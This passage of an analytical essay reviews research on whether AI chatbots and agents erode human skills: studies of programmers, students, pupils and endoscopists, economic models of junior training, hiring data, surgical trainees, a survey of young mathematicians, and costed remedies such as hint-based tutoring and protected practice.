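Like the four people who scored 39%, the two with the highest scores let the chatbot write their code, but they then asked it questions until they understood the code. Typing out the chatbot's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores. Both findings suggest that thinking about the code matters more than producing it. But the groups were tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the chatbot, so the more curious or more able ones may have asked more questions.

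Shen and Tamkin's experiment measured how much people learned about one software library in about an hour, and it found no slowdown from using AI. It doesn't prove that AI makes its users slower and dumber, though Goedecke observes in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that people are treating it as proof. The participants used a chatbot, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from agents, which require less of their users.

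### An experiment with agents

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested something close to that prediction. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web game based on tic-tac-toe. One group had an agent that edited their files directly. The other had a chatbot that gave only general examples of up to five lines, so the students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both groups then answered questions about their own code, mostly from memory, and had 20 minutes to add new features with only the chatbot to help.

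The agent users finished the game faster and more accurately, but they understood their code much less well (*d* > 0.80). They were not much better at adding features, even though they started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of that starting code, the agent users did worse than the chatbot users.

Agent users could inspect each edit before accepting it. The seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, while the six who let changes through automatically averaged 62%. Some of that difference probably existed beforehand, because the careful reviewers also knew more about web programming. Even so, they averaged less than the students who wrote their own code. Reviewing an agent's work therefore seems to teach less than doing the work, which is a problem for any company that expects its reviewers to become experts by reviewing.

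Although this is the most direct evidence about agents, every student had some kind of AI, so the experiment can't show how agent users compare with people working alone. The students also sent the agent about six prompts each and could check what it did, so they didn't fully delegate the task. Balepur and colleagues measured whether students understood a program they had just made, not whether they gained or lost a lasting skill. The other experiments described here concern assistants that answer questions or highlight things on a screen, so their results may not apply to agents.

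### Answers and hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in a journal in 2025, describes a trial in the autumn of 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. PsyPost reports that about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some pupils practised with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, and some without AI.

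According to Fan's summary, the plain chatbot improved pupils' practice results by 48%, but those pupils later scored 17% lower than the pupils without AI on an exam that did not allow AI. The tutoring version improved practice results by 127%, and its users showed no detectable deficit on the exam. Fan notes that this suggests but does not establish that better design can prevent the harm. Both versions used the same model, so any developer or school could make a similar change.

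Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar but smaller effect in adults. In the better controlled of their two experiments on fractions, 585 people worked through 11 problems, and about half of the participants had an assistant based on GPT-5. They then lost access to it without warning, and everyone was given three more problems. People who had used AI solved 71% of these, while the others solved 77% (*d* = −0.20). In the earlier experiment the figures were 57% and 74%, but the rule for excluding participants may have left more people who were weak at fractions in the AI group.

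Most of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and that group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. People don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes, so the drop probably reflects missed practice and less willingness to try. In the first experiment, people who had lost the assistant skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% for the control group, but in the second experiment the difference was small enough to be chance. People were paid whether or not their answers were correct, so they had little reason to persist. Someone who loses an agent in the middle of an important job would probably try harder.

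### Colonoscopies without the AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that professionals lose a skill. According to *AI use in colonoscopy may reduce clinician skills* (Becker's ASC), the researchers analysed more than 2,200 examinations by 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The centres had introduced AI that helps doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The researchers compared examinations the doctors did *without* AI before and after it was introduced.

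Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% afterward. The 95% confidence interval for this six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points, according to HMP Global Learning Network, so the true fall could be slight or very large.

The main objection is that the study had no comparison group of doctors who never received AI, so anything else that changed over the same period could have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), advises caution for this reason. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, which matters because adenomas are much more common in people over 60. That adjustment would not remove the effect of, for example, a heavier workload that left doctors less time for each patient. Following similar centres without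 AI over the same months would have been a better test.

Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may still have been able to recognise an adenoma but searched less carefully without the machine because they had come to expect its help. A hospital could deal with that by reminding them to slow down, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes another study, by Okumura and colleagues, as "a reassuring signal" about doctors who use this kind of AI, but whether the technology deskills them is still an open question.

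### Studies in which people learned more

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found nearly the opposite of what Shen and Tamkin found. In the experiment, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students in one group could use any AI tool, and about 70% did. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, this group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group's 56.3%, or 0.28 standard deviations. A week later its lead was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

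Students with AI access were also more likely to break the rules of the first test. Excluding the rule-breakers reduced the first gain to between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how Contractor and Reyes identified them. Nobody broke the rules in the second test.

Most AI users in this experiment asked for explanations. The 9% who only had AI do the work submitted much better essays than the control group, but their advantage had disappeared a week later, when they had to write without help. This resembles the pattern among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, and the evidence has the same weakness, because only a handful of students delegated the work and they chose to do so.

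Another difference may be time. Both of Contractor and Reyes's groups spent almost the full 35 minutes on the topic, so the students with AI used the time they saved on writing to read and search. People usually delegate a task so they can stop working on it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined millions of interactions on a mathematics platform and compared problems that students could easily paste into a chatbot with graph-based problems, which they could not. Relative to the graph problems, students spent less time on the easily pasted ones after ChatGPT's release and did worse on them in supervised tests. The evidence is observational but covers nearly three years of ordinary study.

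AI can also help people learn at work. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers, but not of junior ones. Senior lawyers may know enough to see why a suggested change is better. Across 14 other studies that Contractor and Reyes combined, AI raised later test scores by an average of 0.19 standard deviations, so the headline experiments that found harm are not typical of the literature. But many of the 14 studies tested systems designed for teaching, while a coding agent is designed to complete the task.

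In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford reviewed research on generative AI in education. Of the 1,686 papers they collected, only 52 met their standard for testing cause and effect. Many of the others, such as surveys and literature reviews, never attempted such a test. But even among 201 recent papers that reported experiments or similar designs, only 32 met the standard. The review concludes that students tend to learn more when they use AI to understand material than when they use it to produce work, although neither use helps consistently. Students also often enjoy working with AI more without learning more.

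Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether any gains last. The evidence of lasting harm is thin too. In a 120-person trial that Fan describes, participants who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. But skilled work takes years to learn, and Fan concludes that no study yet shows whether AI is eroding skills across a whole population. Companies that run AI systems have records of millions of tasks, but they don't test what their users can do without AI.

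### Mistaking the agent's ability for one's own

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people did systematically better with AI than they later did without it. A manager who judged staff by their assisted work would therefore overrate what they could do alone, though the result doesn't show that the staff would overrate themselves.

Contractor and Reyes asked students how much they thought AI affected their scores on the second test. Those who had worked without AI thought it would have raised their score by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the real effect. Those who had been allowed to use it estimated 3.0 points, close to the real effect. Balepur and colleagues' agent users also recognised that they understood their code less well, and Shen and Tamkin's chatbot users reported learning less than the control group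 did. The people who used AI in these studies mostly seem to have known how it affected their learning, but the agent users still preferred to work with an agent.

### Whether the lost skills are worth keeping

One of Balepur and colleagues' students asked, "What's the point of learning all this", when AI can build the website. The question is fair because every experiment here tests people after taking the AI away, which may seldom happen at work. People stopped doing long division when they got calculators, and few regret it. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz, and they expect remembering exact syntax to matter less than designing whole systems. People can also use the time saved on old skills to learn new ones.

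This argument can be strong. Suppose a company's engineers could once fix 80% of outages within an hour. An agent fixes 95%, and after years of relying on it, the engineers alone can fix only 50%. If the agent is available for 99% of outages, the company is far better off than before. Keeping the engineers' skills from declining would let them fix only three more outages in every thousand, which might not justify regular practice.

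But the calculation leaves out the 5% of outages that the agent tries and fails to fix. Those are likely to be the hardest, and the engineers have to deal with them. Bainbridge noticed the same irony in automated factories. The calculation also treats the remaining 1% as bad luck, but the same fault could knock out both the company's systems and the agent, which is when the engineers' old skill would be worth most.

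It is sensible to preserve a skill if people need it to notice, repair or explain failures that nothing else will reliably catch. People don't need to remember the form of a command for this purpose, because the program crashes if the command is wrong. For now, they do need to be able to find errors in code that runs but does the wrong thing, which makes Shen and Tamkin's result on debugging more worrying than their overall result. That could change, since Anthropic's automated check already caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. If software became better than people at finding a certain kind of error, a company would have less reason to preserve that skill in every employee, but it would still need someone who could tell whether the software was checking for the right things.

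### Knowing enough to be responsible

People who lose a skill, or never learn it, find it harder to meet the knowledge condition for responsibility. They may know that agents make mistakes, but knowing which mistakes to expect and how to prevent them takes experience of the work. An officer who had arranged repairs by hand would know that neighbouring boilers often fail in the same cold week, and might have told the agent never to merge two jobs without checking the flat numbers. Her newer colleague might see nothing wrong with the instruction to clear duplicates.

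Software developers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that when they program with AI, they more often lose track of what their code is supposed to do and have less control over its design. They reported little change in how often they find and fix bugs. These are developers' impressions of their own work, but someone who has lost track of a program's purpose is less able to foresee how it could fail.

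The experienced officer's ignorance is partly her own fault, because she chose to stop practising and could have foreseen that she would forget. If her employer gave her the agent and no time to practise, more of the fault is the employer's. Her colleague, who never had the chance to learn, has a better excuse. The manager who put this colleague in charge of the agent doesn't have that excuse, because the manager could have found out what she knew. A programmer who realises that he doesn't understand an agent's code, as Balepur and colleagues' students did, has a poor excuse if he puts it into a hospital's live system anyway.

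Losing the skill also makes it harder to answer for what happened. When the tenant's family asks why nobody mended her boiler, the newer officer can ask the agent and pass on its reply. But an officer who has never arranged a repair can't tell the family whether that reply is true, or whether the same thing could happen to another tenant next week. The PocketOS agent also produced a fluent explanation, and only someone who understood the system could judge how much of it to believe.

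## Who trains the next experts

A housing association can manage with an officer who has never arranged a repair as long as someone else there has. But experienced officers retire, and if other landlords also use agents to arrange repairs, the association can't hire a replacement who learned the work elsewhere. Whether a profession keeps producing experts depends on who pays for beginners to learn, and in many professions beginners have covered that cost themselves by doing routine work.

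### The bargain between juniors and firms

Suppose a junior lawyer's routine work, such as checking contracts, is worth $50,000 a year to her firm. She earns $30,000, and senior lawyers spend $20,000 worth of time teaching her and correcting her mistakes, so the firm breaks even while she learns. If an AI agent can then do the same work for $5,000, the firm would make $45,000 a year by using the agent instead, so training her now costs it $45,000 a year.

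Even if she worked for nothing, the firm would spend $20,000 of its senior lawyers' time to avoid a $5,000 bill. She would have to pay the firm $15,000 a year to cover the difference.

In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano explains why firms don't simply treat the loss as an investment. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that general skills leave with the worker, so a rival that spent nothing on training can hire her by offering a higher salary. Routine work avoided this problem because the firm recovered its training costs while she was still learning. Law firms can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour.

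*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models the bargain over a whole career, with a trainee who has no money and cannot commit to paying later. According to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), AI increases how much a trainee must know before she adds anything to what the software can do alone, but it also lets a fully trained person produce more. In Garicano and Rayo's model, training is certain to remain worthwhile for the firm if a fully trained person produces more than *e* (about 2.72) times as much as a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI.

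A simplified version of the bargain shows where *e* could come from. Suppose the trainee hands over everything she produces for *T* years, and could leave at any time to earn what her skill so far is worth. The firm must hold some knowledge back to give her a reason to stay. If a fully trained person produces *X* a year and money loses value at a rate *r* a year, she will stay only if her starting output is no more than *Xe*^(−*rT*). The firm's total income from her, in today's money, is then *T* × *Xe*^(−*rT*), which is highest when *T* = 1/*r*. Her starting output is then *X*/*e*, about 37% of an expert's. The firm would want to bring a beginner up to that level quickly anyway, so software that can do less does not change the bargain. If software can do more, the trainee has to start at a higher level, which shortens the training and reduces what the firm earns from it, unless *X* has also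 risen enough to compensate.

Falling below *e* removes the guarantee, but training can still be profitable. The junior lawyer's firm might recover its $45,000 if she stayed and soon moved on to work that an agent couldn't do alone.

Training can also get worse without any junior losing a job, as *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) shows. In its model, people work first as novices and then as experts with the same skill as whoever taught them. Suppose the best law firm in a city trains ten juniors. Automation lets it manage with four, and a mediocre firm hires the other six. Output rises immediately and all ten have jobs, but six of them learn from worse lawyers and later pass on what they learned. Those six would be willing to pay for a place at the best firm out of their future earnings, but they can't borrow the money because banks can't repossess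 a skill, and they can't pay the firm by accepting a wage below zero.

The effect reverses if automation lets the best lawyers take on much more work, for instance three cases with four juniors each instead of one case with ten. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better. The model's assumption that juniors acquire all of their mentor's skill is strong, since many people have worked for an excellent lawyer without becoming excellent themselves.

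### When no single bargain has failed

An April 2026 Becker Friedman Institute working paper by Afrouzi and colleagues describes a problem that would remain even if juniors had savings. Suppose a firm with 100 juniors can save $10,000 a year by automating a task that teaches each junior skills worth $300 to their later career. Automating it would cost the juniors $30,000 in total. But no junior would give up more than $300 in pay to keep the task, which is too little to change the firm's decision, and each would prefer that the others take the cut. The firm has no reason of its own to keep the task, because the juniors can take what they learn to a competitor.

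According to Garicano and Rayo, and also Ide, one junior could in principle buy training from one firm, but she can't pay enough. In Afrouzi and colleagues' model, many juniors and firms would have to act together. Economists call the cost in that model an externality, because the people who decide don't bear all of it.

Everyone in the model starts as a worker, whose skill grows at the rate

*φ* = *δ*(*f* − *τ*\*),

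where *f* is the whole range of tasks, *τ*\* is the part that technology performs, and *δ* is how much people learn from the rest. Workers who become skilled enough turn into managers, who use their skill and the same technology to create new tasks. Cheaper technology can therefore increase both *f* and *τ*\*. If there are 100 tasks and technology does 40, workers learn from 60. If cheaper technology raises the numbers to 150 and 70, they learn from 80, but if it raises them to 105 and 80, they learn from only 25.

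Afrouzi and colleagues' main result is that when people can learn a lot from their work, an economy with the same automation technology at the same price can settle into either of two stable patterns. In one, skilled managers create many new tasks, and the workers who do these tasks become skilled managers themselves. In the other, managers have little skill and create few tasks, so the next workers learn little too. Cheaper technology increases learning in the first pattern and reduces it in the second, possibly to zero, which they call a "human-capital trap". Workers are much worse off over their lives in the low-learning pattern, but firms' profits are nearly the same in both, so firms would have little reason to escape it.

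These results depend on some unrealistic assumptions. In the model, people learn in proportion to the number of tasks that workers do, whatever the tasks are, and nobody learns by supervising software or by studying. The whole economy also has a single rate of learning, so no firm can attract juniors by offering better training. Real firms compete in this way, and one that kept a task for its training value could pay all its new juniors slightly less. Afrouzi and colleagues chose their simulation's numbers for illustration and leave it to later research to measure how close any real economy is to the trap.

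### Fewer jobs for beginners

Employment of early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as software development, fell by 16% in relative terms between 2022 and 2025, while employment of more experienced workers stayed stable, according to Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *AI Pushing Students to Consider Changing Majors*. In 2025, Garicano wrote that unemployment among new American graduates had risen by 30% since the pandemic, compared with 18% for all workers, and cited an analysis of LinkedIn profiles which found that hiring of new graduates had fallen by 25%. He called this the weakest kind of evidence, because it shows only that hiring fell as AI spread.

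Companies that hired too many people in 2021 or faced a weak economy would have cut back even without AI. The stable employment of experienced workers is only weak evidence against these explanations, because a company that wants to shrink usually stops hiring before it dismisses anyone, and a hiring freeze mainly affects beginners. A 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen controlled for shocks that affect a whole firm and still found a decline in employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI. However, a firm that had hired too many programmers, but not too many people in other jobs, could still produce the same pattern.

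Ide notes that none of this evidence yet tracks the juniors who missed out. Anecdotally, some graduates are going to smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, as Ide's model predicts. Employment figures also can't show whether the juniors who do find work are learning anything.

### Trainees who could only watch

Matthew Beane, who studies how people learn at work, spent two years observing surgical trainees at five hospitals and interviewed others at leading institutions. In open surgery, the surgeon needs a second pair of hands, so trainees help from the start and gradually take over harder parts of the operation. In robotic surgery, one surgeon at a console controls the instruments and can do most of the operation alone, so trainees did far less and often just watched.

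Beane reported in *Shadow Learning* (2019) that only a minority of the trainees became competent with the robot. This minority specialised in it early and got less general training as a result. They practised on simulators and studied videos. They also operated near the limit of their ability with less supervision than hospital rules required, which could put patients at risk.

These robots made no decisions, and the trainees kept their jobs but lost practice because the expert no longer needed their help. An agent can likewise let a senior lawyer or programmer work without junior help. Fieldwork at a few hospitals shows that a profession can keep its trainees and still fail to train many of them, though it can't show how common the problem is.

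### 268 young mathematicians

In October 2026, Dora Woodruff and two other doctoral students at MIT published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics, from nearly 60 institutions. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics, and 76.3% expected AI to make permanent posts harder to get. While 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, only 8% had decided to.

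Some written answers describe a breakdown in the arrangement for training junior researchers. One respondent, quoted in DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), asked why a university would spend $40,000 a year on a postdoctoral researcher when it could give a professor $2,000 worth of AI use. Students reported that when they took questions to their supervisors, the supervisors told them to ask the AI. Others received AI-generated proofs from several professors who wanted them checked.

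Mathematicians also learn by discussing unfinished work, but some now avoid doing so. One research group shared a problem with a visitor after everyone had agreed to work on it without AI. A few days later, the visitor emailed the group's leader a complete AI-generated proof. Respondents said they had become wary of mentioning their current projects at conferences or listing open questions at the end of a paper.

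The 69.9% figure calls for some caution. Participation was voluntary, and worried people may have been more likely to respond. The question, as quoted in Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026), was only whether the probability of staying had gone up or down "over the last couple of months", and it did not mention AI. Other things were also driving young researchers away. Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S.* (2026) reports that a third of young scientists who had planned academic research careers changed their minds in spring 2025, when the US government was tightening its policies on science funding and foreign students. Those policies cannot easily explain a change of mind in the summer of 2026, but they may have left people with less reason to stay. The answer about changing plans *because of* AI is better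 evidence of AI's effect, although considering a change is far short of leaving.

### Where the learning goes

When an agent solves a problem, some of what a junior would have learned may be preserved elsewhere. For example, suppose the PocketOS agent had fixed the credential mismatch on its fourth attempt.

If the agent has a memory, it may save a note that the staging login expires every month. The note will help with the next mismatch, and PocketOS can probably read it, but it records only the conclusion, not the three failures.

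PocketOS's own records can hold much more, including every command, error message and result. The company could use them to teach a new programmer or to test a rival agent on the same fault. The failed attempts may be the most useful part, because they show which explanations seemed right but were wrong. But the company may delete the records after a few months, before anyone has opened them.

The developer can learn from the task only if it receives the record and its terms allow training on it. Business contracts often forbid such training unless the customer agrees, while consumer terms often allow it unless the user objects. If the developer does train on the record, together with many others, its next model may get better at this kind of repair. PocketOS's competitors would then benefit as much as PocketOS, which would be paying a subscription for a skill its own records had helped to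 create. Becker worried about a trained worker leaving for one rival, whereas all of PocketOS's rivals could use the trained model at once.

A programmer who delegates a task to an AI agent learns only what she reads of the agent's work. If she had solved the problem herself, she could have taken the knowledge to her next job, but she probably has no right to take the agent's logs. Delegation therefore moves knowledge from workers to the companies that own the records and models, even when none of it is lost.

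People can also have a complete record of an AI's work without understanding it. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers. According to DeepTech, the proof is about 17 million lines of code, and a computer has checked all of it. Mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere then began writing a version that people could follow. One of the survey's respondents compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain tops, which you can cross safely without knowing why it has to be there if you have never climbed through the valley.

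### What would keep people learning

The table applies four remedies to the junior lawyer whose routine work an agent can do for $5,000. It assumes that a senior lawyer's time costs $200 an hour and that everyone works 46 weeks a year.

| Remedy | Yearly cost for one junior | Evidence that people learn more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI that gives hints and makes her attempt each step | Mostly slower work | Trials with pupils and students, tested soon after the lessons |
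| Keeping a tenth of the routine work for her | $4,500 | Indirect, from students who wrote their own code |
| An hour a week in which a senior lawyer questions her about the agent's work | $9,200 | A few programmers who asked a chatbot to explain its code |
| Refunding 90% of her wages | $27,000, which taxpayers cover | None about learning itself |

Tutoring designs have the best evidence. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial in which an AI tutor made students complete the reasoning themselves. They learned more in less time than students in an active-learning class. Nobody tested them later without the tutor, so the advantage may not have lasted. The Turkish pupils who received hints instead of answers did take an exam without AI, and showed no detectable loss. A law firm's agent could hold back its list of problems in a contract until the junior had written her own.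 But a junior with a deadline will be tempted to switch to an agent that does the work for her, so the firm would have to give her time to do her own review first.

Protected practice means keeping some work for people even though an agent could do it more cheaply. A tenth of the junior's routine work costs $5,000 in wages and teaching but would cost $500 with the agent, so protecting it costs an extra $4,500, as the table shows. This assumes she spends the rest of her time on work that covers its cost. Beane's trainees lacked this kind of practice, and Balepur and colleagues' students understood their code better when they had written it themselves. No one knows how much practice a lawyer or a surgeon needs, and a tenth of routine work may be far too little.

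Explanation duties require people to show that they understand work they didn't do, as the STOC conference does with its videos. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, propose that mathematics departments rely less on papers alone and more on discussion, oral examination and mentoring when they train and hire people. But people don't learn how to find an argument by following a finished one. DeepTech reports that more than half of the mathematicians surveyed would rather leave than only digest AI proofs.

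The other three remedies assume that the junior has a job, and subsidies can help her get one. Garicano points to Singapore, which refunds up to 90% of wage costs to firms that provide certified training. For the junior lawyer this would be $27,000, reducing the firm's loss from $45,000 to $18,000 a year. He also suggests that competitors could share the cost of training, which would make poaching matter less. Kellogg Insight mentions asking trainees to accept lower pay for an extended period after they qualify, but that puts the cost on the people with the least money and works only if they can't leave. None of these payments guarantees learning. Singapore's requirement of certified training is important because a subsidised junior who passes every contract to an agent costs the public $27,000 and may learn very little.

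Afrouzi and colleagues would tax the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidize the creation of new ones at the same rate. Taxing the technology as a whole could backfire, since managers also need it to create new tasks. They consider a wage subsidy less precise but still useful. A tax office would find their preferred scheme hard to run, because a firm could use the same agent to replace tasks or to create them, and the office would have to decide which the firm was doing.

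People take years to become experts, so a profession has to decide how many to train long before it knows how many it will need. All this spending would be wasted if agents improved so much that nobody needed the experts. Garicano accepts that AI will keep improving and says that any remedy must allow for it. Training too many experts wastes money and some people's time, but a profession that trains too few may find that the people who could have taught the next group have retired. That risk is a good reason to keep some beginners practising even where an agent is already cheaper.
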